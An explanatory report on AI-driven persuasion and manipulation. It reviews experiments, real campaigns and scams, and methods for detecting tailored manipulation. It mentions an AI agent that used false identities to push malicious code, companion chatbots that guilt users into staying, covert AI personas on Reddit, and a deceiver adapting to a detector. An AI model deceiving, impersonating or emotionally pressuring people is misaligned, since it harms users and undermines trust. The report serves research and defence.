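The safeguards in these experiments probably make some results too low and others too high. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions. Among the remaining participants, those with low self-esteem tended to make more harmful financial choices, so the excluded people might have been easier to manipulate than those who took part. A fraudster can look for such people, and Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to single out vulnerable users in simulation.

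Ethics boards also rule out the most powerful appeals. A fraudster can make someone believe their child is in danger or their savings are about to disappear. A trial with invented supplements and a three-dollar bonus can't measure how people decide under that kind of pressure.

On the other hand, people with little to lose have little reason to be careful, and the experiments made it harder for them to check what they were told. Akbulut and colleagues didn't let participants leave the browser window, and Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers not to look books up online. A real investor can read reviews or ask a friend, although a fraudster may try to prevent this by insisting on secrecy or haste.

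Consent affects the results too. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but didn't know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record their clicks. Some may have clicked because they were expecting mail connected with the study. The link led to a survey, so the click rate doesn't show how many would have handed over a password or money. Real targets haven't consented to anything. For example, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an AISI test that went wrong, in which an AI agent created false identities and used them to try to get a real software maintainer to approve malicious code.

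Volunteers in experiments also have conversations they might never have otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 people used a chatbot for four weeks before some of them got a version that covertly promoted universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, this version had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, these would be shifts of about 0.9 and 9 points. The chatbot could be very persuasive, but the subject rarely came up. A shopping assistant doesn't have this problem, because customers come to it to ask about products.

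Debriefing participants about what really happened protects them, but it also prevents researchers from seeing how long the harm would have lasted. Salvi and colleagues used the debriefing as a further test by offering people the dollar again after telling them which books were sponsored. In the three groups with persuasive chatbots, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly a seventh of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, perhaps because they liked it, or because learning about the sponsor did not undo the effect of the chatbot's arguments.

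## Observed use in politics, fraud and commerce

Some campaigns, governments, criminals and companies keep data on the individuals they try to persuade. They have little reason to test fairly whether the data helps, and even less to publish the result. Most of the evidence comes from regulators, leaks and the companies whose software the persuaders used.

### Cambridge Analytica

The consultancy Cambridge Analytica sold American campaigns advertising targeted by personality, roughly what the research on Facebook likes seemed to make possible. In September 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a conference in New York that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and match political advertisements to it. He said it held four or five thousand pieces of data on each person. The firm worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's.

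Some of Cambridge Analytica's data came from a personality quiz by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. About 270,000 Facebook users took the quiz. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data on users' friends, so Kogan's app may have collected data on up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never seen the quiz. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the quiz-takers, because the app falsely told them it would not collect their names or other identifying details.

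The firm did build models of individual targets, but they were probably not very accurate. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the firm's computers and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used standard methods and widely available software. The models had some success with people whose data had gone into building them, but the regulator thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. It also found that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about how the firm was advertising them. *The New York Times* had reported in 2017 that in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate.

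It is unclear how much the personality profiles helped the Trump campaign, whose digital director, Brad Parscale, said it didn't use them. Nobody measured their effect on votes, which would have required withholding the tailored advertisements from a random group of voters. About 78,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election, so even an effect too small to detect could have mattered.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

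The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a study that its researchers never formally published. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue with them. Posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to write comments there from accounts posing as ordinary users. Neither the posters nor the moderators knew, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

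The researchers assigned each post to one of three versions of the program. The first received only the post. The second also received guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had made from the poster's earlier Reddit activity. The third had extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

According to the researchers' draft, posters gave a delta to 18% of the comments written with the inferred attributes, 17% of those written without them and 9% of those from the third version. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026, written for the research organisation Forethought) puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of real users. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's tests, in which paid raters judged arguments written for the same kind of forum.

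The gap between 17% and 18% is more informative about target models than the gap between 3% and 18%, which news coverage concentrated on. The draft's analysis covered fewer than 500 posts, so the true difference between the 17% and 18% versions could be about eight points in either direction. Still, the result is consistent with the large trials, in which facts about a person's background added little. The version without attributes was also tailored to the poster, because its input included their own account of why they held the view, which is the information that belief-responsive dialogue relies on.

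The comparison with ordinary users is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose at random which version answered a post, but they could not assign people to write the human comments, some of which were quick remarks by users who weren't trying very hard. In addition, one account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Someone who claims personal experience is offering evidence as well as an argument, and an honest opponent without that experience can't match it. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the false identities.

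Posters came to the forum ready to change their minds, and publicly awarded a delta to a comment that persuaded them. A delta doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted. Because the posters had never agreed to take part, nobody could ask them about this or check whether the guesses about their age and politics were right.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. Other researchers therefore can't reanalyse the data properly.

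Linch calls the study unethical but thinks its deceptiveness makes it more informative, since harmful persuasion in the real world will also be unethical. This is right about the setting, because the posters were real and didn't know anyone was testing them, but it doesn't fix the problems with the study's measurement.

### Influence operations

An influence operation is a covert campaign to steer public debate, often on behalf of a state. The most obvious use of a language model in such a campaign is to write large amounts of text in good English, which doesn't require a model of the target's beliefs and goals.

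OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. The data-centre comments exploited a worry that many Americans already had, and they were the same for everyone. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of the six-level Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their material spreads. Most of the posts OpenAI found had attracted little or no visible response.

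Text may be the least important part of an influence campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network linked to the Russian group Rybar, in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts were.

An operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 spread much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the company put it in Category 5, the first time it had disrupted an operation at that level. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material.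 Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. The operation spread through people and institutions, and there is no sign that it tailored messages to individual readers. The scale measures only how far material spreads, so a Category 5 rating doesn't show that the operation changed anyone's mind.

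### The GoLaxy documents

The best evidence that anyone profiles individuals for such campaigns is a leak of 399 pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two researchers at Vanderbilt University, Goldstein and Benson, described the leak in *The New York Times* in August 2025 and later published the files in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The company denied the claims about its work.

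The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports on an analysis of the leaked files by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. GoLaxy held about 23 million household registration records and detailed profiles of 170 Taiwanese politicians, covering their party, career, education, religion and home. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also reports profiles of more than 5,000 accounts belonging to people in Taiwan.

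The numbers for the United States are less certain. The essay reports that at least 117 members of Congress were profiled, and The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* specifies 117 Republicans. The Online Citizen instead describes a dashboard covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat in 2021 and 2022. These accounts may describe different parts of the files, or someone may have misread the number. Axios could not independently verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

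Someone may use a profile of a politician to decide whom to attack or court without writing that politician a message. When the documents do describe tailoring messages to readers, the messages are mostly tailored to groups. One project was to sort people named in at least 50,000 news articles into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 people in each group. Another was to use at least 100 invented personas and ten scripted scenarios to imitate the preferences and speech of target audiences.

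Benson told The Record that the personas were "very, very tailored", and Goldstein said that generative AI makes it possible to create personas that are "in theory" tailored to an individual. The words "in theory" matter because parts of the leak are pitches to senior officials who might fund the work, and such pitches can exaggerate. Cambridge Analytica, for example, claimed far more in its sales pitches than its models could do.

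Outsiders have found only modest activity by GoLaxy. Doublethink Lab confidently attributed just four social media accounts to the company. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, reports that the known accounts were at an early stage and that the company was short of money and had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook. To avoid detection, GoLaxy had stopped running accounts in bulk and instead made each one behave like a single person, which made expansion costly. Ohlberg describes the company as part of a large Chinese industry that mainly monitors domestic opinion for hospitals, courts and local governments, and whose systems mostly still depend on human operators.

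The leak therefore documents individual profiles, and plans for tailored messages, but contains no measured effect on anyone's opinions.

Some campaigns single out individuals to frighten them. OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on operations with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The tactics included forging documents and impersonating American officials to intimidate critics of the Chinese government. An operator who threatens a dissident needs personal details, such as their address and who they are close to, but this is coercion, and its success would be little evidence of how well persuasion works.

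### Fraud and recruitment

Unlike propagandists, fraudsters can measure their success by the money they take. The same OpenAI report describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted. Human staff, helped by ChatGPT, later pressed him for larger and larger payments.

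The scammers kept a simple model of each victim. They gave each person a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take from that person at the end, and ChatGPT compiled these values into daily reports. They used the estimate to decide how much to demand. To tailor the argument to each man, they would have needed to know more than his means, though the chatbot's questions would have supplied some of that information too. The scammers' messages suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Even with a verified total, it would take a comparison group to show how much the questions or the estimates added.

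Much of the fraud in the report works by finding people who already suit the message, rather than tailoring the message to each person. One group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. Its targets all wanted their money back, so a single story fitted them all. The FBI warned that the scheme preyed especially on elderly people's distress and hurry to recover their savings. An earlier group targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. OpenAI believes that how a scam reaches people plays a large part in whether it succeeds, however much AI it uses, but says its evidence is too patchy for reliable comparisons.

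Individual targeting is clearer in attempts to approach officials. Users of a small set of accounts, probably in China, asked ChatGPT for information about particular Americans and drafted emails to state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company. OpenAI says the emails resembled social engineering, which means tricking someone into giving access or information. In the controlled phishing trial, messages based on individual profiles did no better than one that experts wrote for a whole group, but those volunteers had much in common. A generic email may work less well on an official with an unusual job.

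AISI cites reports that people linked to states have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, and that extremist groups have used it to recruit more people. It adds that such examples don't show how effective the influence is. A false CV tailored to a vacancy does use a model of what the employer wants, but most of that model comes from the job advertisement.

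### Chatbots that remember their users

Users tell chatbots their concerns, so a company that runs one doesn't need to steal data or guess. The student who avoids the stop-smoking programme for fear of gaining weight would probably never reveal that fear through Facebook likes, but might well ask a chatbot about it. If the company stores the conversation, it has a record of the one belief that the health adviser didn't know about.

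Companies have begun to use people's conversations with chatbots for advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. It said it would not use conversations about religion, politics, health or sexual orientation for this purpose. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It matches the advertisements to the subject of the conversation and, if the user allows it, to earlier chats. OpenAI says advertisers can't influence the chatbot's answers.

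Using conversation data to choose which advertisement to show is microtargeting with better data. The wording is usually the same for everyone who sees the advertisement. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's boots within its own reply would be closer to the e-book experiment, in which 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored book. It is hard to tell from outside whether conversation data makes advertisements more persuasive. People who have just asked about hiking may already be about to buy boots, so a high purchase rate wouldn't show that the advertisement caused the purchases.

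Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers want users to spend time on them. In a 2025 working paper from Harvard Business School, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies that six such apps gave when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used guilt, hints at something the user would miss, or other tactics to keep the user in the conversation. None of the replies from one app, designed for mental wellbeing, did this.

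The researchers then tested these tactics in controlled conversations with American adults. With the most effective, people kept talking up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as they did with an ordinary farewell. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app. The tactics require no memory of the individual, because the app only has to detect a goodbye. A companion with a long memory could make the guilt more specific, but the study didn't test that.

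Gausen reports AISI research in which people who used AI companions over time wanted more contact with them but enjoyed it less. People grew more attached to a chatbot with moderately relationship-seeking behaviour than to the one with the most. A company that trained its chatbot to keep people using it longer could reach that moderate level by trial and error, without intending to create dependence.

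### Where the missing effects might be

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that language models have had no visible influence so far, although they should have by now if they persuade people as well as laboratory trials suggest. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily, and in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messages would have produced a late swing towards the Republicans, which the polls would have partly missed.

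The result is evidence against a very large effect. But many other things move elections, and polls that miss by four points can't detect a shift of half a point. The spending shows how many advertisements campaigns made with AI, but not whether they used target models, since a campaign can send the same AI-made advertisement to everyone. It also doesn't cover conversations, where the laboratory effects are largest.

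Tadepalli's evidence on chatbots is more relevant. One campaign used them to text with voters, and only 1.7% of those contacted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% continued for an hour or more. If the chatbot moved everyone who replied by ten points on a 100-point scale, about as much as in the large British trial, the average shift across all the voters contacted would be 0.17 points, which no poll could detect. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, gives an even lower response rate, with 73 of 8,000 people willing to talk to an AI about politics.

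Simon likewise treats attention as a separate obstacle from persuasion, and the harder one. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. Generating a chatbot's words costs almost nothing, so most of that money must go on getting people to read them. On this view, the laboratory results hold for people who are paying attention. Tadepalli goes further and concludes that the experiments measure persuasion under the easiest conditions, because the volunteers give their full attention, trust the source by default and may not hold their views very firmly.

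Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and estimates that AI's overall ability to influence people is between a typical person's and a typical professional's. The estimate covers much more than arguing in text, including building relationships and holding a crowd's attention, so it doesn't conflict with trials in which language models beat champion debaters.

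Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it isn't happening. The Zurich accounts argued for months with people who had come to a forum to have their opinions scrutinised, and the forum learned of it only because the researchers disclosed it. AI companies can report only what passes through their own systems, which excludes operators who run an open model on their own computers. ChatGPT refused when the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise links an operation that Anthropic exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

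This reply has limits, because a campaign that changed millions of minds would have to reach millions of people, some of whom would notice. A campaign against a few hundred officials or investors could more easily succeed in secret, and a good model of each target would also be most worth the effort there. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. The Category 5 operation of October 2026 is an exception, though apparently not because a chatbot argued well.

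Adoption may also be slow. The trial in which language models beat expert canvassers appeared five months before the midterms, in June 2026, when most campaigns had already hired their staff and bought their advertising. Ohlberg found that Chinese firms were still testing fully automated systems. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI's small effects today are a poor guide to later ones because AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, but the midterms can't test that forecast.

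The greatest obstacle for the campaigns' text messages was getting people's attention, which a chatbot already has if people confide in it every day. Even so, the covertly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week trial barely changed opinions, because its subject seldom came up. A company that carries advertisements could measure how much using its stored conversations increases sales by ignoring them for a random share of users and comparing what the two groups buy. Large advertising platforms routinely run randomised tests, so some may already have measured this.

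## Tests of ways to detect personalised manipulation

Suppose a volunteer raising money for a hospital tells a professor about its cancer research and tells the parent of a deaf child about its hearing equipment. Both statements are true, and only someone who heard both would notice the tailoring. If the volunteer also wants each listener to think that most of the money goes to the cause they heard about, the volunteer has deceived at least one of them with a statement that would pass a fact-check.

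A detector therefore usually needs more information than the message contains. It might use what the target knows about themselves, the messages other people received, the persuader's internal workings, or an expectation of how an honest persuader would behave.

### Training and warning the target

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tested whether people can learn to spot advertisements aimed at their personality. They showed 284 women in Britain ten beauty advertisements from the Facebook experiment by Matz and colleagues, five written for extraverts and five for introverts. The women said whether each one was aimed at someone like them. Those who had just answered eight questions about their extraversion and seen their score were right 90% of the time. Those who had instead answered questions about their attitude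 to technology were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A second experiment, with 544 people, tested parts of this training. People who read a description of extraversion got 72% of answers right, barely more than the 70% for those who read an irrelevant description. People who answered the extraversion questions without seeing a score got 83% right, compared with 67% for those who answered irrelevant questions. To benefit, people apparently have to think about themselves, not just know that the trait exists.

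Real targets have a harder task than the participants, who knew that every advertisement was aimed at some personality type and whose training pointed them to the right trait. A real target doesn't know which trait an advertiser has used, if any. The experiments also didn't measure whether people who spotted a matched advertisement found it less persuasive.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* measured persuasiveness in three experiments with 1,767 people. Each person rated 15 political advertisements on a five-point scale. Five were mismatched to the person's openness to experience, five were matched to it, and five were matched but came with a pop-up warning. Matching raised the ratings by 0.15 to 0.22 points, and the warning lowered them by only 0.03 to 0.06.

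The researchers conclude that the warning had practically no effect, because its effect was reliably smaller than 0.126 points. But 0.126 points is more than half of the advantage from matching, so a warning that removed half of that advantage could have led to the same conclusion. On a simple average of the three experiments, the warning removed about a quarter of the advantage, which is still a weak defence.

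The pop-up's wording may have contributed. It said that the advertisement seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to the reader, which some people may have taken as a recommendation. Participants also knew that they had given the researchers their personality data themselves, by filling in surveys. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite earlier research in which advertisements became less effective when people found out that the advertiser had used information collected elsewhere or inferred without asking them.

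Warnings during a conversation have done better. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with the help of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to manipulate the user in 10 of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them or by praising a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than a nearby one. For some participants, a second language model monitored the conversation. When it flagged possible manipulation, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to think again.

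People who could dismiss the dog's warning followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, and 13% of them chose the worse hotel. People who had no help followed 71.7% of the suggestions, and 50% of them chose the worse hotel. People who had to type an answer to the dog followed 63.0%, and those briefed before the conversation followed about 60%. With 30 people in each group, neither of these rates differed reliably from the rate for people who had no help.

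The dog didn't make people better at reporting manipulation, and 80% of all participants never marked a manipulative reply. People may have seen no need to mark a reply that the dog had already barked at. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, the monitoring model wrongly flagged about four of the 18 ordinary replies, so nearly a third of the barks were false alarms. The dog may also have made people warier of everything GPT-4o suggested, and results for the manipulative suggestions alone can't show whether it put them off good advice.

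Another possible safeguard is to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but this made people easier to persuade in the experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026). Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed. Tomaino suggests that participants saw little point in arguing with an AI.

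Legal duties to disclose the use of AI may therefore weaken one of the target's defences. But people may argue harder about subjects that matter more to them than exercise times, and disclosure may also make them more careful about what they reveal.

### Classifying manipulative text

A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, can sort far more messages than any person could read. But it has to learn to recognise manipulation, usually from examples that people have labelled. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used film scripts to make one of the first such collections, *MentalManip*.

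Manipulation is rare even in films, so the researchers first searched for likely dialogues, using 175 phrases typical of manipulators and a small classifier. To train the classifier, they had GPT-4 pick out manipulative dialogues, then checked 1,378 of its choices and agreed with only 464. Three students then read each dialogue from the search and said whether it contained manipulation and, if so, which technique the speaker used and which weakness of the victim it exploited.

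In the final collection of 4,000 dialogues, all three students agreed in 73% of cases on whether there was manipulation (a kappa of 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less often about the victim. The label closest to a model of the target is the one for the weakness that the speaker exploited. It requires two students to have chosen the same weakness, and only about a fifth of the dialogues have it.

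*SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) argues that films follow familiar patterns that everyday talk may lack, so it uses conversations from reality shows. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, collected 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos. Agreement between readers was slightly lower, with a kappa of 0.52. They tested several classifiers on dialogues where all three readers had agreed, about 70% of which were manipulative. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their figures.

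| Classifier | Manipulative dialogues caught | Harmless dialogues wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Chat | 95% | about 85% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | about 57% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, trained for the task | 83% | 23% | 81% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 70% |

GPT-5 Chat did hardly better than a program that calls every dialogue manipulative. It made the opposite mistake on courtroom dialogues, where it caught only 46% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Making it stricter or more lenient in both settings would therefore improve its results in one and worsen them in the other. Newer models may do better, but they will still face dialogues that human readers disagree about, which this test left out.

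As with lie detection, most flags will be false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose a company runs the trained Phi classifier on a million conversations, of which 1% are manipulative. It would catch about 8,300 of the 10,000 manipulative conversations but also flag about 229,000 harmless ones. Only one in 29 flagged conversations would be manipulative. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 23% to about 0.8%.

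Language models are much better at recognising open persuasion techniques. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 label videos for ten strategies, such as emotional appeals and citing authorities. Its labels matched human ones 98% of the time. A charity's story about a child losing their hearing is plainly an emotional appeal, but whether it is manipulative depends on whether the story is true, whether it bears on the decision, and what the charity left out, and the text may reveal none of this.

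*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) reports a related test in which a fallacy classifier flagged 30 of 53 arguments that human readers had confirmed as valid. As the title suggests, the classifier seems to have identified the type of argument, not whether the argument was sound. A manipulation classifier that works this way would flag honest emotional appeals.

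People and AI judges also disagree about manipulation. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, people who checked an automated scorer's findings rejected about a third of those labelled "Manipulation", compared with about a fifth for most other techniques. In *CogManip* (2026), the scores that people and an AI judge gave to 1,680 dialogues had a correlation of 0.459, even after the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person scored. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores, although the researchers treat the correlation as support for the judge.

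Even a detector that interpreted text perfectly would fail to flag the volunteer's true sentence about cancer research. It would also need information about where the money goes or what the volunteer tells other people.

### Comparing messages to matched users

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name. An auditor can test a chatbot similarly, using artificial users whose messages are the same except for one trait or belief.

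Suppose a charity's chatbot talks to 200 artificial users who mention they are professors and 200 who mention they are plumbers. It brings up cancer research with 150 of the professors (75%) and 90 of the plumbers (45%). The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 39, so the chatbot is almost certainly tailoring its appeal to the user's job. One conversation with a professor and one with a plumber would have shown very little, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

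The auditor also has to decide what counts as a difference. The microtargeted messages that Argyle and colleagues tested differed a lot in wording but little in argument, so the amount of tailoring an audit found would have depended on which it compared.

To look for manipulation and not just tailoring, the auditor could vary a trait that shouldn't affect how much pressure the chatbot applies. Suppose 200 users mention that they have recently been widowed and 200 don't. The chatbot tries to make 30% of the widowed users feel guilty, but only 2% of the others. The auditor doesn't know these rates and has only a classifier as accurate as the trained Phi model. The classifier flags about 41% of the conversations with widowed users and 24% of the rest.

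A flag from this classifier is weak evidence that any single conversation is manipulative, but false alarms occur in both groups and largely cancel out when the groups are compared. The 17-point difference in flag rates has a confidence interval of 8 to 26 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can also correct for the classifier's errors. Each extra manipulative conversation raises the expected number of flags by 0.83 − 0.23 = 0.60, so a 17-point difference in flag rates implies a difference of about 28 points in manipulation rates, which matches the true figure. This works only if the classifier is equally accurate for both groups. If talk of bereavement causes extra false alarms, the chatbot will appear to manipulate one group more even when it doesn't, so people should read a sample of conversations from each group.

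An auditor can find only the differences they test for. Williams and colleagues' chatbots singled out 2% of simulated users, and an auditor who varied the wrong traits would have missed this. But testing many traits produces false positives. If an auditor tests 40 traits that make no difference, each at the 5% significance level, two will seem to matter on average. The auditor should therefore use new conversations to retest any trait that seems to matter.

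Dialogue that responds to a person's beliefs is harder to audit, because even an honest persuader, such as the health adviser, should give different answers to people with different fears. The auditor therefore has to compare things that should stay the same from person to person, such as how often the replies are false or leave out a known drawback.

Outside auditors also struggle to imitate a user's history. A new account has no stored memories, past purchases or connected bank account for the chatbot to use. The company that runs the chatbot could do a better audit by copying real accounts, changing one stored fact in each copy, and sending the same message from the original and the copy.

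### Probing the persuader's internal activity

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads something from those numbers:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the model's internal numbers at some point in the conversation. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples, such as conversations with people whose personality they know. If the probe scores extraverts higher than introverts in new conversations, the model's internal activity contains information about extraversion.

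*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes to detect the target's personality, the persuader's strategy and whether the target was persuaded. The probes could track persuasion through a conversation and identify where it failed. Persuasion succeeded only in the last turn or two of artificial conversations, but peaked around the middle of human ones. A monitor designed around artificial conversations might therefore focus on the wrong part of human ones. The researchers hope that similar probes could detect deception and manipulation, and point out that probes need much less computing power than a language model reading every conversation.

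A probe's mistakes are hard to interpret. If it gives a low extraversion score for an extraverted user, it may have misread the language model, or it may have correctly read the model's mistaken estimate of the user. An investigator wants to detect the model's estimate even when it is wrong, but the labels used to train the probe usually record the user's actual traits.

Even when a probe accurately detects information about a user, the persuader may not be using it. A language model may register that a user is elderly, for example, without treating them any differently. To test this, researchers could change the internal signal and see whether the messages change, much as Sahin and colleagues changed a model's answers by altering signals for outdated beliefs. Researchers would need access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders have only for open models. They would also need to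 know which traits to look for, which is a problem for audits too.

### Noticing a deceiver one can't model

A target can sometimes detect deception without knowing how it works. Alon and colleagues designed a method for this called ℵ-IPOMDP. An IPOMDP is a formal description of an agent that plans while uncertain about other agents' minds. The agent starts with a list of the kinds of opponent it can model. If the opponent's behaviour fits none of them, the agent concludes that the opponent is of a kind not on the list and starts to defend itself.

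They tested it in simulations of a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver is a level-0 agent, so it doesn't expect the sender to model it. It can imagine senders who offer random amounts, and senders who start low and raise their offer when the receiver refuses. The receiver gains nothing by refusing a random sender, so it accepts whatever such a sender offers.

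A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It makes one high offer and then mostly low ones. Under Bayes' rule, the receiver never becomes suspicious, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce this sequence as any other. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The ℵ method adds two tests. One checks whether the offers look typical of each kind of sender on the list, for instance by seeing how much the file-compression program gzip can shrink them. Repetitive offers shrink more than random ones. The other checks whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range it would expect from that kind of sender.

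For example, suppose the sender offers 0.8 once and then 0.1 eleven times, for a total of 1.9. Random offers average 0.5, so 12 of them should total about 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Fewer than one random sender in 1,000 would offer 1.9 or less in total, even though this exact sequence is as likely as any other.

The receiver permanently rules out each kind of sender that fails either test. Once it has ruled out every kind, it refuses all further offers. These refusals cost both players money, but a sender who can predict them has a reason not to provoke them.

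The deceiver in the simulations knew how the detector worked. It still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some of them more generous. In one setting, this reduced the ratio of its earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. In a second game, where one player's gain was the other's loss, an agent with the detector detected its opponent's odd behaviour and switched to the move with the best worst-case result. The opponent then stopped trying to deceive it, and neither player gained or lost anything overall.

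The detector has to balance missed deception against false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver mistook truly random senders for deceivers, refused their offers and earned less than it could have. No setting worked best against every sender, and the receiver can't adjust its settings to a deceiver it can't model. A simple mistake in its expectations could also trigger the detector. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive detector to paranoia.

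They suggest that a similar method could monitor language models, but the test about earnings would be hard to apply to most conversations. An investor can notice that an adviser's funds keep doing worse than promised, whereas the professor gives ten pounds once and never sees what the charity spends it on.

### What each method needs and can catch

The methods differ in the access they require and in how well they can detect tailoring based on the target's profile or replies.

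| Method | Access needed | Profile-based personalisation | Belief-responsive dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the target | The target's own messages | Can catch it if the target knows which trait to look for | Untested in these experiments |
| Text classifier, with or without live warnings | The text of the message or conversation | Catches only messages that look manipulative in themselves | Can catch pressure that builds over several turns, but not tailoring as such |
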